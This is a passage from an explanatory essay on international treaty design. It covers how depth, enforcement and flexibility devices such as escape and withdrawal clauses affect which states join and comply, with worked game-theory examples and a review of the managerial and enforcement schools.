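# Escape clauses, strict enforcement and who joins a treaty

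## Treaty depth, participation, enforcement and flexibility

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. No world government enforces it, so any penalty for breaking it has to come from the other parties or from a body they created, and that body has only the powers the parties consented to. A state that dislikes the penalties can decline to join. If drafters make a rule strict enough to bind a powerful state, that state may therefore refuse to sign.

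Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, describes two broad routes for a government that wants an ambitious treaty. It can keep the membership small and like-minded, or widen it with inducements: side payments, technical assistance, and clauses that let a party delay, suspend or end its obligations. On one view, such clauses are necessary to get reluctant states to join; on another, they leave the treaty with little substance. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, asked whether states must sometimes choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a wide community around it, and answered that they did not know. The same question arises in treaties on trade, ozone, landmines, international crimes, climate and arms, and would arise in a treaty on advanced AI.

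### Depth, participation, compliance and enforcement

A treaty's depth, as Downs and colleagues define it, is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Economists also use the word to mean how far a trade agreement reaches into domestic regulation.

Participation means which states become parties to a treaty, and how many. The number of parties alone can be misleading. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal point out in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that many states produce some oil, copper or bauxite, but a few dominate the output of each. A bauxite treaty with a hundred members would cover little of the world's production if the large producers didn't join.

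Compliance is conduct that matches what the treaty requires, whether that is a lot or a little. Enforcement is the use or threat of penalties to make violation unattractive. For Downs and colleagues, the penalty only has to hurt the violator at least as much as the violation benefited it. It need not be fair or proportionate to the damage.

A country can comply fully with a treaty that has no depth, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Norland catches 100,000 tonnes of herring this year and, because its fleet is ageing, would catch 90,000 tonnes next year without a treaty. If it signs a treaty that caps next year's catch at 95,000 tonnes and lands 90,000, it complies fully, but the treaty has zero depth because it required no change. If the cap is instead 60,000 tonnes and Norland lands 70,000, it breaches the treaty but still catches 20,000 tonnes less than it would have without one.

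The example assumes that somebody knows what Norland would have caught without the treaty, but in practice this is an estimate. Downs and colleagues suggest basing it on either the situation at the time of signing or the trend in the years before, and they concede that both are crude. The 95,000-tonne cap looks like a cut of 5,000 tonnes when compared with this year's catch, but it requires no cut when compared with the trend.

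For most of the history of the international whaling treaties, total quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, writes Raustiala (2000) in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*. Reported compliance was nearly perfect, but the quotas changed almost nothing. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. Raustiala distinguishes compliance from effectiveness, which he defines as the desired change in behaviour that a rule causes. His example of the opposite pattern is speed limits, which most drivers exceed but which still slow traffic. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* likewise treats compliance and effectiveness as separate scales, so a rule can score high on one and low on the other.

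### Automaticity

Automaticity is the degree to which a penalty follows from a finding of violation without a further political decision.

Under the weakest enforcement provisions, the parties only consult each other. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Barbara Koremenos's 2016 book on treaty design, draws on a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations. About half of these agreements have provisions for settling disputes, some of which only encourage friendly negotiation. Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements have formal punishment provisions, compared with a much smaller share of the environmental and security agreements.

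At the next level of enforcement, a political body can act, but its members can block it. The UN Security Council, for example, can impose sanctions on a state, but any of its five permanent members can veto the resolution. A permanent member can therefore shield itself and friendly states from Council action.

The third step is a ruling adopted by reverse consensus, which means that it takes effect unless the members reject it by consensus. Under the dispute rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a consensus exists when no member present formally objects. To block a ruling, the losing state must therefore persuade everyone, including the state that won, whereas it could block the ruling alone if adoption required consensus.

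A penalty fixed in advance is at the top of the scale. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set emission targets for industrialised countries, had such a penalty, so nobody had to vote on its size. For every tonne by which a country exceeded its target, 1.3 tonnes came off its allowance for the following period, according to a brief by Climate Action Network (2021), a coalition of environmental groups. A country that overshot by 10 million tonnes would have its next allowance cut by 13 million tonnes.

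Someone still had to decide whether a country had complied. The compliance procedures, published by the UN's climate convention (UNFCCC 2005), aim to "facilitate, promote and enforce compliance" and create a committee with a facilitative branch and an enforcement branch. Climate Action Network reports that the committee's membership was an important issue throughout the negotiations because most governments believed that members might decide cases in the interest of their home countries or regions. This is to be expected, since governments that cannot influence the penalty have reason to try to influence the decision on compliance instead.

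Whether a penalty is automatic is also separate from how severe it is. A penalty can also be only partly automatic. The WTO authorises retaliation against a state that persists in a violation, but the injured state has to impose the retaliation itself and bear the cost. The Kyoto deduction could affect only a country that accepted a target for the next period.

### Flexibility devices

Flexibility devices are treaty provisions that let obligations vary between parties or over time. Helfer sorts them by stage in a treaty's life (entry into force, operation, ending) and by whether one state can invoke them alone or several must agree. Sorting them by what they change is more useful for studying who joins. The table applies each device to the herring treaty.

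| What changes | Device | In the herring treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Grace period | Poorer states get ten extra years before the cap binds them |
| Content | Adjustment | The parties lower the cap, and the new figure binds all of them without new ratification |
| Content | Imprecision | The text demands a "sustainable" catch and gives no tonnage |
| Coverage | Reservation | On joining, Norland declares that the cap does not apply to its northern waters |
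| Coverage | Opt-out | The text lets a state join without accepting the fisheries tribunal |
| Temporary relief | Escape clause | After a crop failure, a state may exceed the cap for one year if it notifies the others |
| Membership | Withdrawal clause | A state may leave after twelve months' notice |

A reservation and an opt-out can have the same effect, but the joining state writes the reservation itself, whereas the negotiators have all agreed beforehand to an opt-out that is in the treaty's text. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a reservation as a unilateral statement by which a joining state purports to exclude or modify the legal effect of certain provisions.

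The terminology is not settled. Helfer sometimes calls an escape clause an opt-out, and a contributor to Opinio Juris' *IL/IR Symposium* (2013), an international law blog's discussion of his chapter, was unhappy with the word "escape" because the relief is only temporary. Using an escape clause is still distinct from withdrawing from a treaty, because the state remains a party and expects to resume its obligations.

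Adjustment can tighten the treaty for every member, including a state that voted against the change, whereas all the other devices in the table loosen it for some members. A cautious government may therefore count adjustment as a risk of joining.

Koremenos (2016) reports in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* that 19 percent of the agreements in the same UN-registered sample have an escape clause and 70 percent have a withdrawal clause. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, have no escape clause, no withdrawal clause and no time limit. The use of reservations depends heavily on the subject. By the time the agreements entered into force, states had attached reservations to 32 percent of the human rights agreements and 1 percent of the economic ones.

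Treaties are usually easy to leave formally. According to Helfer, most withdrawal clauses require six or twelve months' notice but no explanation. Some treaties, most notably in arms control, require an explanation but generally let the departing state judge whether its reasons are sufficient. States withdraw regularly but infrequently. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, affecting only 191 of 5,416 treaties.

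### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why treaties need enforcement. Two states share a herring stock, and each can either hold back or overfish. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 3 a year. If both overfish, each gets 1. If only one overfishes, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each state gets more by overfishing (4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, 1 instead of 0 if it overfishes). Both therefore overfish and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

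Repetition can change this result because the victim can retaliate the next year. Suppose each state holds back until the other cheats, then overfishes for good. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how much the government values later years. The discount factor, δ, measures this as the value today of one unit of benefit a year from now. A government with a δ of 0.95 treats 100 next year as worth 95 now, an interest rate of about 5 percent. A government that expects to lose office soon may have a much lower δ.

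Losing 2 in every later year is equivalent to losing 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Holding back is worthwhile if this loss is at least as large as the gain of 1, which is true when δ is at least one third.

A deeper treaty sets stricter limits, so the stock recovers and mutual restraint brings each state 4 a year. But with a larger stock, a state that cheats can now take 7. Cheating gains 3 at once and loses 3 in every later year, so δ must be at least one half to sustain cooperation. The deeper treaty is better for both states, but it needs more patient governments or harsher penalties to hold. Koremenos and colleagues measure the severity of an enforcement problem by this threshold, the lowest discount factor that can sustain cooperation. Downs and colleagues reach the same conclusion about depth with a model of tariff cuts.

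The model assumes only two states, each of which sees what the other did. With three states, overfishing to punish one that cheats also hurts the one that complied. For similar reasons, Koremenos and colleagues conjecture that membership becomes more restrictive as the enforcement problem becomes more severe. They add that penalties only work if the states meant to apply them have an incentive to do so.

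### When a state joins

The considerations so far can be put on one line. A state joins if

G − C − P + F + A ≥ O

G is a state's gain from other states' restraint, C is its cost of complying, and P is the penalties it expects to pay. F is the value to it of its escape options, which are the rights to suspend, opt out or leave. A is any aid it receives, and O is what it gets if it stays outside the treaty. To avoid double counting, C and P must be calculated as if the treaty had no escape options, because F already includes whatever those options save.

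This condition is a summary, not a result from the literature. It combines the inducements that Helfer lists with the requirement of Koremenos and colleagues that states must gain from an institution over the long haul or they will abandon it. The condition must therefore hold after a state joins as well as before. The gains and costs are those the government counts, which may differ from the country's. Downs and colleagues note that political leaders can benefit from giving in to protectionist lobbies even when consumers lose.

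O is the easiest term to overlook, because it depends on whether the treaty goes ahead without the state. Suppose that for Norland G is 10, C is 6, P is 2, F is 1 and A is zero, and membership is worth 3. If the treaty would collapse without Norland, staying out would leave it with the old overfished sea, worth 0, so it joins. If the others would go ahead regardless, Norland could benefit from most of their restraint without limiting its own fishing. If that is worth 8, it stays out. If the members would then ban imports of Norland's fish, reducing that value by 6, staying out would be worth only 2 and Norland would do better to join.

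Drafters can make it less attractive to stay outside a treaty. Some treaties enter into force only once particular states have ratified, so those states cannot stay out while the others cut back. The United States and the European Communities used a rougher method in founding the WTO. In the mid-1990s they withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which had special provisions for developing countries, and ratified the WTO agreements as a single package. Developing countries could no longer keep the old arrangement, which they might have preferred, and Helfer says this forced them to accept a broad set of obligations that favoured American and European interests.

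The terms also affect one another, which causes much of the disagreement about escape clauses. Heavier penalties raise P for Norland, but they also raise G by making the others less likely to cheat. An escape clause raises F for Norland, but the others have the same clause, and Norland's G shrinks every time they use it. Whether a given clause brings a state in or only makes the treaty less worth joining depends on which of these two effects is larger, and that can't be determined from the inequality.

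## Whether high compliance shows success or shallow commitments

If states kept their treaties without being threatened, the penalties in the joining condition would hardly matter, and drafters could leave them out to attract reluctant members. States do keep most of their treaties, and few treaties punish anyone. The international lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations probably observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum* (Crossen 2003) reports that most scholars accept this. It cites a study by Edith Brown Weiss and Harold Jacobson of five environmental treaties, including the conventions on trade in endangered species and on dumping at sea. They found that compliance with the treaties was about as good as, or better than, compliance with national law in the United States and with European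 rules in the European Union.

Two schools of thought draw opposite conclusions from this record. The managerial school holds that most violations come from unclear rules or weak capacity, so help, transparency and negotiation work better than penalties. The enforcement school holds that compliance is high because most treaties require little of their members, and that a deep treaty needs penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

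### The managerial school

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, argue that nobody can verify the overall level of compliance. They therefore treat the claim that states generally comply as a working assumption, as is the claim that states cheat whenever it benefits them, and they argue that the first is plausible and useful. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, gives one reason compliance is hard to measure, which is that a compliance rate needs a denominator and it is far from clear what that would be. A state that stays out of its neighbour's fishing grounds for a year might have complied once or 365 times, or it might have stayed out only because it had no interest in fishing there.

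Governments are likely to comply partly because they usually work out their interests before they sign. For the ozone negotiations of the 1980s, the United States prepared its position under a council of nine Cabinet secretaries, the budget director and the trade representative. A treaty that survives such a process probably suits the government that signs it. Bureaucracies also follow rules out of habit, and officials feel some duty to keep promises. In the first decade of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), most of the people at its meetings had drafted it, and breaking their own rules would have embarrassed them personally. Chayes and Chayes also cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of US foreign relations and identified only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether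 to comply.

Chayes and Chayes think that when states fall short, the cause is often something other than a decision to cheat: ambiguous language, limited capacity, or social or economic change that the government cannot control. If the herring treaty demands a "sustainable" catch, Norland and its neighbours can disagree in good faith about the tonnage. Norland may pass the right law but have only two patrol boats to enforce it. Or another fishery may collapse and send hundreds of unlicensed boats after herring. Chayes and Chayes argue that other parties often rightly accept such explanations, and that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, given the interests that the parties wrote it to protect.

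Penalties do little to address these causes, since a fine doesn't clarify a vague clause or provide a patrol boat. They can also harm the states that impose them. Downs and colleagues quote an early typescript of Chayes and Chayes's book *The New Sovereignty*, which warns that a state that retaliates may lose the violator's support later, or start a chain of retaliation that does more damage than the original breach. Ronald Mitchell, another managerial writer, adds that retaliation in kind also hurts states that complied, as in the herring fishery with three states.

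Chayes and Chayes call the legitimacy of sanctions "deeply suspect" because sanctions mostly work against poor and politically weak countries, and only major powers can impose them alone. They would rather improve dispute settlement, give technical and financial help, and above all make governments' conduct visible. A government that expects to be found out expects to gain less from cheating, whether or not a sanction follows.

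### The selection problem

Downs and colleagues accept most of this description but reject the conclusion. They argue that states choose their treaties from an unlimited range of possible ones, and rarely spend years negotiating a text that they expect the parties to keep breaking. The treaties that exist are therefore mostly ones that states can keep with the enforcement available, which is usually very little. Compliance would be high whether states kept any promise without penalties or made only promises that needed none, so an observer can't tell which is true from the compliance rate alone.

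They compare the mistake to that of a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals by 75 percent, hears few wrong notes, and decides that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces.

This is the selection problem, the mistake of crediting a treaty for states' good conduct when they chose the treaty because it suited what they would do anyway. The managerial school's own account of how governments prepare for negotiations gives more reason to suspect this problem. If nine Cabinet secretaries make sure that a treaty suits the United States, American compliance afterwards is poor evidence that the treaty changed anything.

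Counting how often states punish each other does not help either. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) points out that states seldom have to carry out a threat that works, so rare punishment may mean that penalties are irrelevant or that they deter very well.

Downs also doubts that the three causes are always innocent. Negotiators who cannot agree may write a vague clause on purpose so they can still announce a treaty. If the vagueness were an accident, states would be eager to clear it up once it caused trouble. Capacity is also partly a choice, because governments decide how much to spend on inspectors and how closely to supervise them. If the response to every failure is more aid, other governments may conclude that failure is not very serious.

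### The tariff model

Downs and colleagues use a model of two trading states to show why a shallow treaty can hold with little enforcement and a deep one cannot. Without a treaty, each state charges a 100 percent tariff. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same percentage. Each government would prefer to keep its own tariff while the other cuts, because its leaders gain politically from protecting domestic industries. If either cheats, both return to high tariffs for a set number of periods. The discount factor is 0.95.

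A 5 percent tariff cut, from 100 to 95, holds if cheating is punished for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments. Even if the punishment never ends, the deepest cut that holds is 37.19 percent, which leaves tariffs at about 63 percent. With any deeper cut, a government would gain more from cheating once than it would lose in an endless trade war.

In these figures, the temptation to cheat also grows faster than the cut. Let B be the benefit that the treaty brings each state per period, and T the extra gain from cheating for one period. A cheat loses 0.95B from one period of punishment, and 0.95B + 0.90B, or 1.85B, from two. The 5 percent cut needs two periods of punishment to deter cheating, so T must lie between 0.95B and 1.85B. With endless punishment, the cheat loses 0.95B/(1 − 0.95), or 19B, so T is 19B at the limit of 37.19 percent. That cut is about seven times as deep as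 the 5 percent cut, but the temptation is at least ten times as large relative to the benefit.

The temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the other state's cut because each government starts at the tariff it wants, 100 percent. Giving up the first percentage point hurts it almost not at all, but each further point hurts more than the one before. The other state's cut brings a benefit from the first point, and that benefit grows at first roughly in proportion to the cut. In the quadratic version of the model that Downs and colleagues give in an appendix, the gain from cheating, T, equals kx², where x is the size of the cut and k is a constant. Doubling the cut quadruples T, while the benefit grows much more slowly.

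The 37.19 percent figure comes from payoffs chosen for the illustration and is not an estimate of how far real tariffs can fall. Most real tariffs are far below 63 percent. The direction of the effect carries over to actual treaties, but only where each side would gain by cheating while the other complies. It does not apply to a treaty that merely coordinates, such as one on how ships signal an emergency, since nobody gains by using a different signal.

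The punishment can also come from outside the courts. Downs and colleagues count unilateral retaliation by a trade partner and a linked concession on another subject, as well as enforcement through domestic courts.

### Evidence from existing treaties

If the enforcement school is right, treaties with weak penalties should mostly be either shallow or widely broken. Downs and colleagues find shallow ones in the nuclear arms talks of the Cold War. The interim agreement from the first round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze land-based intercontinental missile launchers at the number the United States already had and the number the Soviet Union had or was building. The second agreement, SALT II, allowed each side's total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues also regard the first cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals as shallow, though others dispute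 this.

Their main example of a deep treaty that states broke is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. It limited aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one were each 20 percent larger than announced. Although the treaty left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, its tonnage limits were clear, and these navies had the capacity to weigh their ships. Compliance was also poor for decades under eleven international fisheries commissions. Developed states were often the main violators, and scholars agree that they could have afforded to monitor their fleets.

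The oil tanker case is more revealing because the managerial school uses it too. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then switched to regulating equipment and required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, although these cost money and reduced cargo space. Compliance became almost perfect. Mitchell, who studied the change, stresses that an inspector can see a tank far more easily than a discharge at sea. But the new rules also let ports detain a ship without the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Because transparency and a credible penalty were introduced together, the case does not show which of them raised compliance, though it is evidence against the view that penalties are useless.

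The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are the hardest cases for the enforcement school. The strategic arms reduction treaty, START, cut nuclear delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues admit that some deep treaties need little enforcement, but they question whether these treaties were as deep as they look, because the estimate of what Moscow would have built without them rests on the behaviour of a Soviet state that was ceasing to exist. They may well be right, but if theorists can reclassify every deep treaty that holds without penalties as shallow by changing the estimate of what states would have done without it, no evidence could count against their theory.

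Testing many treaties avoids the problem of choosing cases to suit the argument. Downs reports such a test in his 1998 article, using scores from an unpublished paper that he and two colleagues presented at a conference in 1997. They examined fifty multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five used wording too vague to classify, and ten specified a sanction, fines or enforcement in domestic law. They scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

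They scored depth as the change in behaviour since signing, not the change that the text required, which limits what this correlation can show. An agreement with an ambitious target that everybody ignored would count as shallow. The correlation might therefore mean that states attach penalties to demanding treaties, as Downs argues, or that penalties make states carry out treaties that were no more demanding than others. Both readings favour enforcement. On a third reading, though, governments that already planned to change course accepted penalties because they did not expect to incur any. The selection problem thus affects this test too, and restricting the sample to treaties that the United States had signed adds to it. Downs calls the depth measure "admittedly crude" and asks readers to treat such data with scepticism.

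### Whether shallow treaties deepen

A shallow treaty might still be worth having if it leads to deeper cooperation later. Some scholars, whom Downs calls transformationalists, recommend starting with nearly every state as a member, few firm duties, near-unanimous decisions, and no coercive enforcement. They expect governments that keep talking and sharing information to come to want more cooperation. In their view, strict penalties at the start do harm because they keep out the states that most need persuading.

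Downs found fourteen agreements of this kind among the fifty and compared them with seven that smaller groups had founded with much stronger enforcement and then opened to others. The median agreement with a soft start achieved significantly less cooperation than the median stricter one, even after he allowed for the number of members, and nearly a third of the fourteen appeared to have achieved nothing. The seven stricter agreements increased their membership by 308 percent on average.

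This comparison is weak evidence because it covers only twenty-one agreements and uses the same depth scores as before. Percentage increases also look large when the starting number is small. A treaty that grows from 10 members to 41 has grown by 310 percent but may still lack the states that matter. The comparison does cast doubt on the assumption that a soft start reliably leads to a deep treaty. Downs does not claim that the stricter route always works, and he notes that it needs a small group whose cooperation is valuable on its own. Whether deeper treaties lose members in general is a separate statistical question.

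### Screening and constraining: the IMF's Article VIII

The case studies cannot show what a member would have done outside the treaty. Comparing many members with many nonmembers comes closer to showing this. A state that accepts the obligation in Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty must keep its current account free of restrictions, which roughly means letting its residents obtain foreign currency to pay for imports and other everyday transactions abroad. A state cannot formally withdraw the commitment, and the IMF neither rewards states directly for accepting it nor punishes them for declining.

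In a 2000 study, Beth Simmons argued that governments sign to reassure markets and then comply because breaking a legal promise would damage their reputation. She estimated that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than nonsignatories to impose restrictions, with other measured differences held constant.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reexamined the same data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories imposed restrictions in 26 percent of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), and nonsignatories in 76 percent (1,326 of 1,746). But much of the change came before signing. Among states that later signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent, and the drop began about four years before signing. This is partly because the IMF usually presses a member to lift its restrictions before urging it to sign.

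Simmons had controlled for measurable conditions such as economic growth. Von Stein worried about conditions nobody had measured, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, which could lead it both to sign and to avoid restrictions. Her statistical model jointly estimates which states sign, which signatories impose restrictions, and which nonsignatories do. It allows the unexplained part of signing to correlate with the unexplained part of restricting. Among signatories that correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured conditions that led states to sign also made them less likely to impose restrictions. Among nonsignatories it was −0.34, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. She concluded that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain states.

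Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A demanding promise should attract mainly governments that expect to keep it, but it can still constrain them later, when unforeseen circumstances make breaking it attractive. They added that some of the improvement before signing may be an effect of the treaty, if governments prepare to be credible members. Von Stein had considered this and found it unlikely, partly because restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing.

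Simmons and Hopkins traced most of the gap between the two estimates to changes other than von Stein's correction for selection, especially how her model handled the time since a state's last restriction. When they removed only that correction, the estimated effect rose just slightly, from 13 to 16 points. They also objected that one of her variables predicted signing almost perfectly by construction, which makes the estimates unreliable.

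They then tried to match each state that signed with a similar period in the history of a state that did not, requiring both to have imposed restrictions equally often in the previous four years. They used openness to foreign capital and membership of the trade regime as signs of political will. They found matches for 42 to 47 of 66 signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data.

| Estimate | Fall in the chance of restrictions, in percentage points | 95 percent confidence interval |
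|---|---|---|
| Simmons's study of 2000 | up to 27 | |
| Von Stein's model, as Simmons and Hopkins reran it | 13 | −4 to 29 |
| The same model without the correction for selection | 16 | 3 to 31 |
| Matched pairs, year of signing | 18 | −1 to 36 |
| Matched pairs, year after signing | 24 | 4 to 43 |

The first three rows refer to states in the second year after their last restriction. The intervals overlap too much for the exchange to settle the size of the effect. Matching also assumes that no important unmeasured difference remains between the paired states, a limit that Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge. About a third of the signatories had no close match, and the comparison ends one year after signing. The IMF has generally not let a state sign while its restrictions are in place, so part of the early drop may reflect this entry requirement rather than fear of breaking a promise.

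The lower estimate of the effect is still substantial. It implies that a nonsignatory in that second year has a 24 percent chance of bringing restrictions back, compared with 11 percent for a signatory. States clearly selected themselves into Article VIII, but the evidence leans towards it also having constrained them to some extent.

### What each side concedes

Even if Article VIII has a real effect, that would not show which school is right, because they define enforcement differently. International lawyers tend to look for formal penalties. Downs counts anything that makes cheating less attractive, including a withheld loan, exclusion from other agreements, and a loss of reputation. If a government lifts its restrictions because it fears for its standing with investors, a managerial writer can say that no sanction was necessary, and an enforcement theorist can say that investors supplied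 one.

Each side also concedes points to the other. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that full compliance with the whaling quotas did not save the whales, and they treat compliance only as a rough first guide to whether a treaty works. They also accept that states sometimes evade a treaty by advancing a convenient reading of it. Downs accepts that most agreements need little enforcement and that joint problem-solving is often the best response when one of these goes wrong. Downs and colleagues go further and say that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Reconnaissance satellites, for example, helped arms control by reducing the need for costly and controversial inspections on the ground.

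The enforcement school has the better argument about the remaining treaties, the deep ones that give governments a strong reason to cheat, although its evidence is weaker than its reasoning. It must also explain why governments so rarely adopt the penalties it recommends. Downs and colleagues answer with the example of the old trade regime. Political leaders wanted open trade most of the time, but they knew that in a recession, or after a foreign competitor's breakthrough, domestic industries would reward them handsomely for protection. They therefore kept penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they could still cheat when the political gain was large.

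Downs suggests that leaders held back from a tidier-looking solution, a clause that permits violations in an emergency, because they could not say in advance which emergencies they would need it for and feared that rival governments would invoke it whenever they liked.

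## The case that escape clauses make strict treaties acceptable

Imposing a penalty for using an emergency clause answers both of Downs's objections to it. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model a treaty that lets a government temporarily suspend its obligations if it accepts a penalty each time. Negotiators then don't need to list future emergencies, and rival governments have no reason to invoke the clause unless they want relief badly enough to accept the penalty. They argue that such a clause makes a treaty easier to conclude, more durable and deeper.

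### The rational design framework

Rosendorff and Milner wrote their article for a project on rational design, a research programme that explains treaty features as states' deliberate answers to cooperation problems. Koremenos and colleagues, who led the project, compare international institutions on five design features:

- membership, or who may join;
- scope, or which issues the institution covers;
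- centralisation, or whether a single body carries out shared tasks such as collecting information and judging disputes;
- control, or how members make decisions, including who has a veto;
- flexibility, or how the rules accommodate new circumstances.

They attribute differences in these features to four kinds of cooperation problem. An enforcement problem exists when states gain by cheating. A distribution problem exists when several agreements would each be better for everyone than no agreement, but states disagree about which to choose. For example, Canada and the United States may know how many salmon their fleets will catch in total and still have to divide them. The third kind of problem depends on the number of states and how unequal they are. The fourth is uncertainty about what other states are doing, what they want, or what the world is like. For instance, the states that claim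 the Spratly Islands do not know how much oil lies there.

Koremenos and colleagues offer sixteen conjectures that link the problems to the features, each assuming all else is equal. The table gives the three on flexibility and the one on membership under enforcement problems. The last column shows how well the project's eight case studies supported each of these four. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) reviewed the case studies in *Rational Design* at the end of the project.

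| Conjecture | Reasoning | Case studies |
|---|---|---|
| "Flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world" | States dislike risk and fear being stuck with a deal that turns out badly | 5 for |
| "Flexibility increases with the severity of the distribution problem" | States bargain less hard over terms that they can revisit | 3 for, 1 against |
| "Flexibility decreases with number" | With more members, renegotiation costs more and self-serving use of a clause becomes more tempting | 1 for |
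| "Restrictive membership increases with the severity of the enforcement problem" | A club can reserve its benefits for states that contribute | 3 against |

Koremenos and colleagues expected states to deal with cheating by keeping likely cheats out, but this membership conjecture failed. Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach, who wrote the project's study of environmental treaties, pointed out that a river treaty without the upstream polluter does nothing for the river. If the state with the strongest reason to cheat is also the one whose conduct matters most, the others have to find terms it will accept.

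Those terms need not include an escape clause. The Netherlands was too weak to coerce France over pollution of the Rhine, so it paid France to reduce it. In the joining condition, this payment counts as aid (A), not escape options (F). Mitchell and Keilbach add that states prefer rigid rules when each side's benefit depends on the other doing exactly what it agreed to do in an exchange. For example, a government that pays a polluter to stop will not want the polluter to have the right to resume polluting.

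The evidence for the flexibility conjectures is also weaker than it may appear from the table. The contributors studied institutions that states had succeeded in creating, and Koremenos and colleagues concede that this may bias the results. If a treaty has flexible terms and its members faced an uncertain future, the members may have agreed only because of those terms, or they might have signed without them. Researchers would also need to study failed negotiations to tell which.

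### Why binding terms are hard to agree

The second conjecture in the table draws on *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998). Fearon pointed out that states have to choose an agreement before they can enforce one. Earlier theorists thought the shadow of the future (how much states care about their later dealings with each other) helped cooperation by making retaliation a serious threat. Fearon showed that it also makes states bargain harder.

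In his model, two states can choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Suppose cooperation brings a total benefit of 1 a year. One deal gives Norland 0.7 and its neighbour 0.3, and the other reverses the shares. Until one gives in, each loses 0.5 a year because they are not cooperating. Economists call such a contest a war of attrition. Once one state gives in, they begin a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal the other wanted, and any cheating ends their cooperation for good.

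The state that holds out longer gains an extra 0.4 a year for as long as the deal lasts. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, this is worth 4 today, and at 5 percent it is worth 8. Waiting also costs a patient government less, because it values a deal next year almost as much as a deal now. If the states do not settle immediately, Fearon's formula for the average delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

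where x and y are one state's shares under the two deals, r is the discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs of having no deal. In the example the delay is 0.25/r, or two and a half years at 10 percent and five years at 5 percent. A wider gap between the deals lengthens the delay. If the states expect the gains from cooperation to end at some point, they settle sooner.

The formula does not include the size of the penalty, so once penalties are large enough to sustain either deal, harsher ones add no delay. Enforcement matters because it makes better terms worth holding out for. If both governments expect that nobody will enforce the treaty, either can concede the better deal at once and ignore it later. A strict treaty can therefore take longer to negotiate than one that nobody expects to be enforced. Fearon adds that states negotiate seriously only where they expect to be able to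 monitor and enforce the result. Observers therefore seldom see talks on subjects where enforcement is hopeless, which may make bargaining look like the main obstacle to cooperation.

Powerful states gain most from holding out. Fearon treats a state as powerful on an issue if it loses little when there is no agreement. When neither state knows how much the other loses without a deal, the one that loses less holds out longer and is more likely to get the deal it prefers. A weak state will put up with an unequal treaty because it would lose more if cooperation ended.

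If a treaty expires or comes up for renegotiation after five years, winning better terms is worth less, because the state that gives in lives with the worse terms for a shorter time. Rosendorff and Milner think that renegotiating a whole treaty is usually a greater burden than including an escape clause, and that a clause can have a similar effect on bargaining.

### How a priced escape clause works

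Rosendorff and Milner's model concerns tariffs, but it also fits the herring treaty. The payoffs are the same as before (3 a year each for restraint, 1 each for overfishing, and 4 and 0 if only one overfishes), so cheating normally gains a state 1. The model adds random shocks to political pressure, which make cheating much more valuable to a government in some years. With tariffs, the cause might be a sudden rise in imports or a technology that threatens an industry. In Norland it might be a crop failure that causes a food shortage. Each government knows how much pressure it faces this year but not how much the other faces, and neither can predict the pressure in later years.

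Without an escape clause, the states can again threaten to end cooperation for good if either cheats, a strategy called a grim trigger. This deters all cheating if

δ > B/(L + B)

where δ is the discount factor, B is the largest gain that cheating can ever bring in one year, and L is what a state loses each year once cooperation has ended. In the herring treaty L is 2. If B is always 1, the threshold is one third, as in the earlier example. If a crop failure can raise B to 12, the threshold rises to 12/14, or about 0.86. The treaty has to withstand the worst emergency, even if emergencies are rare.

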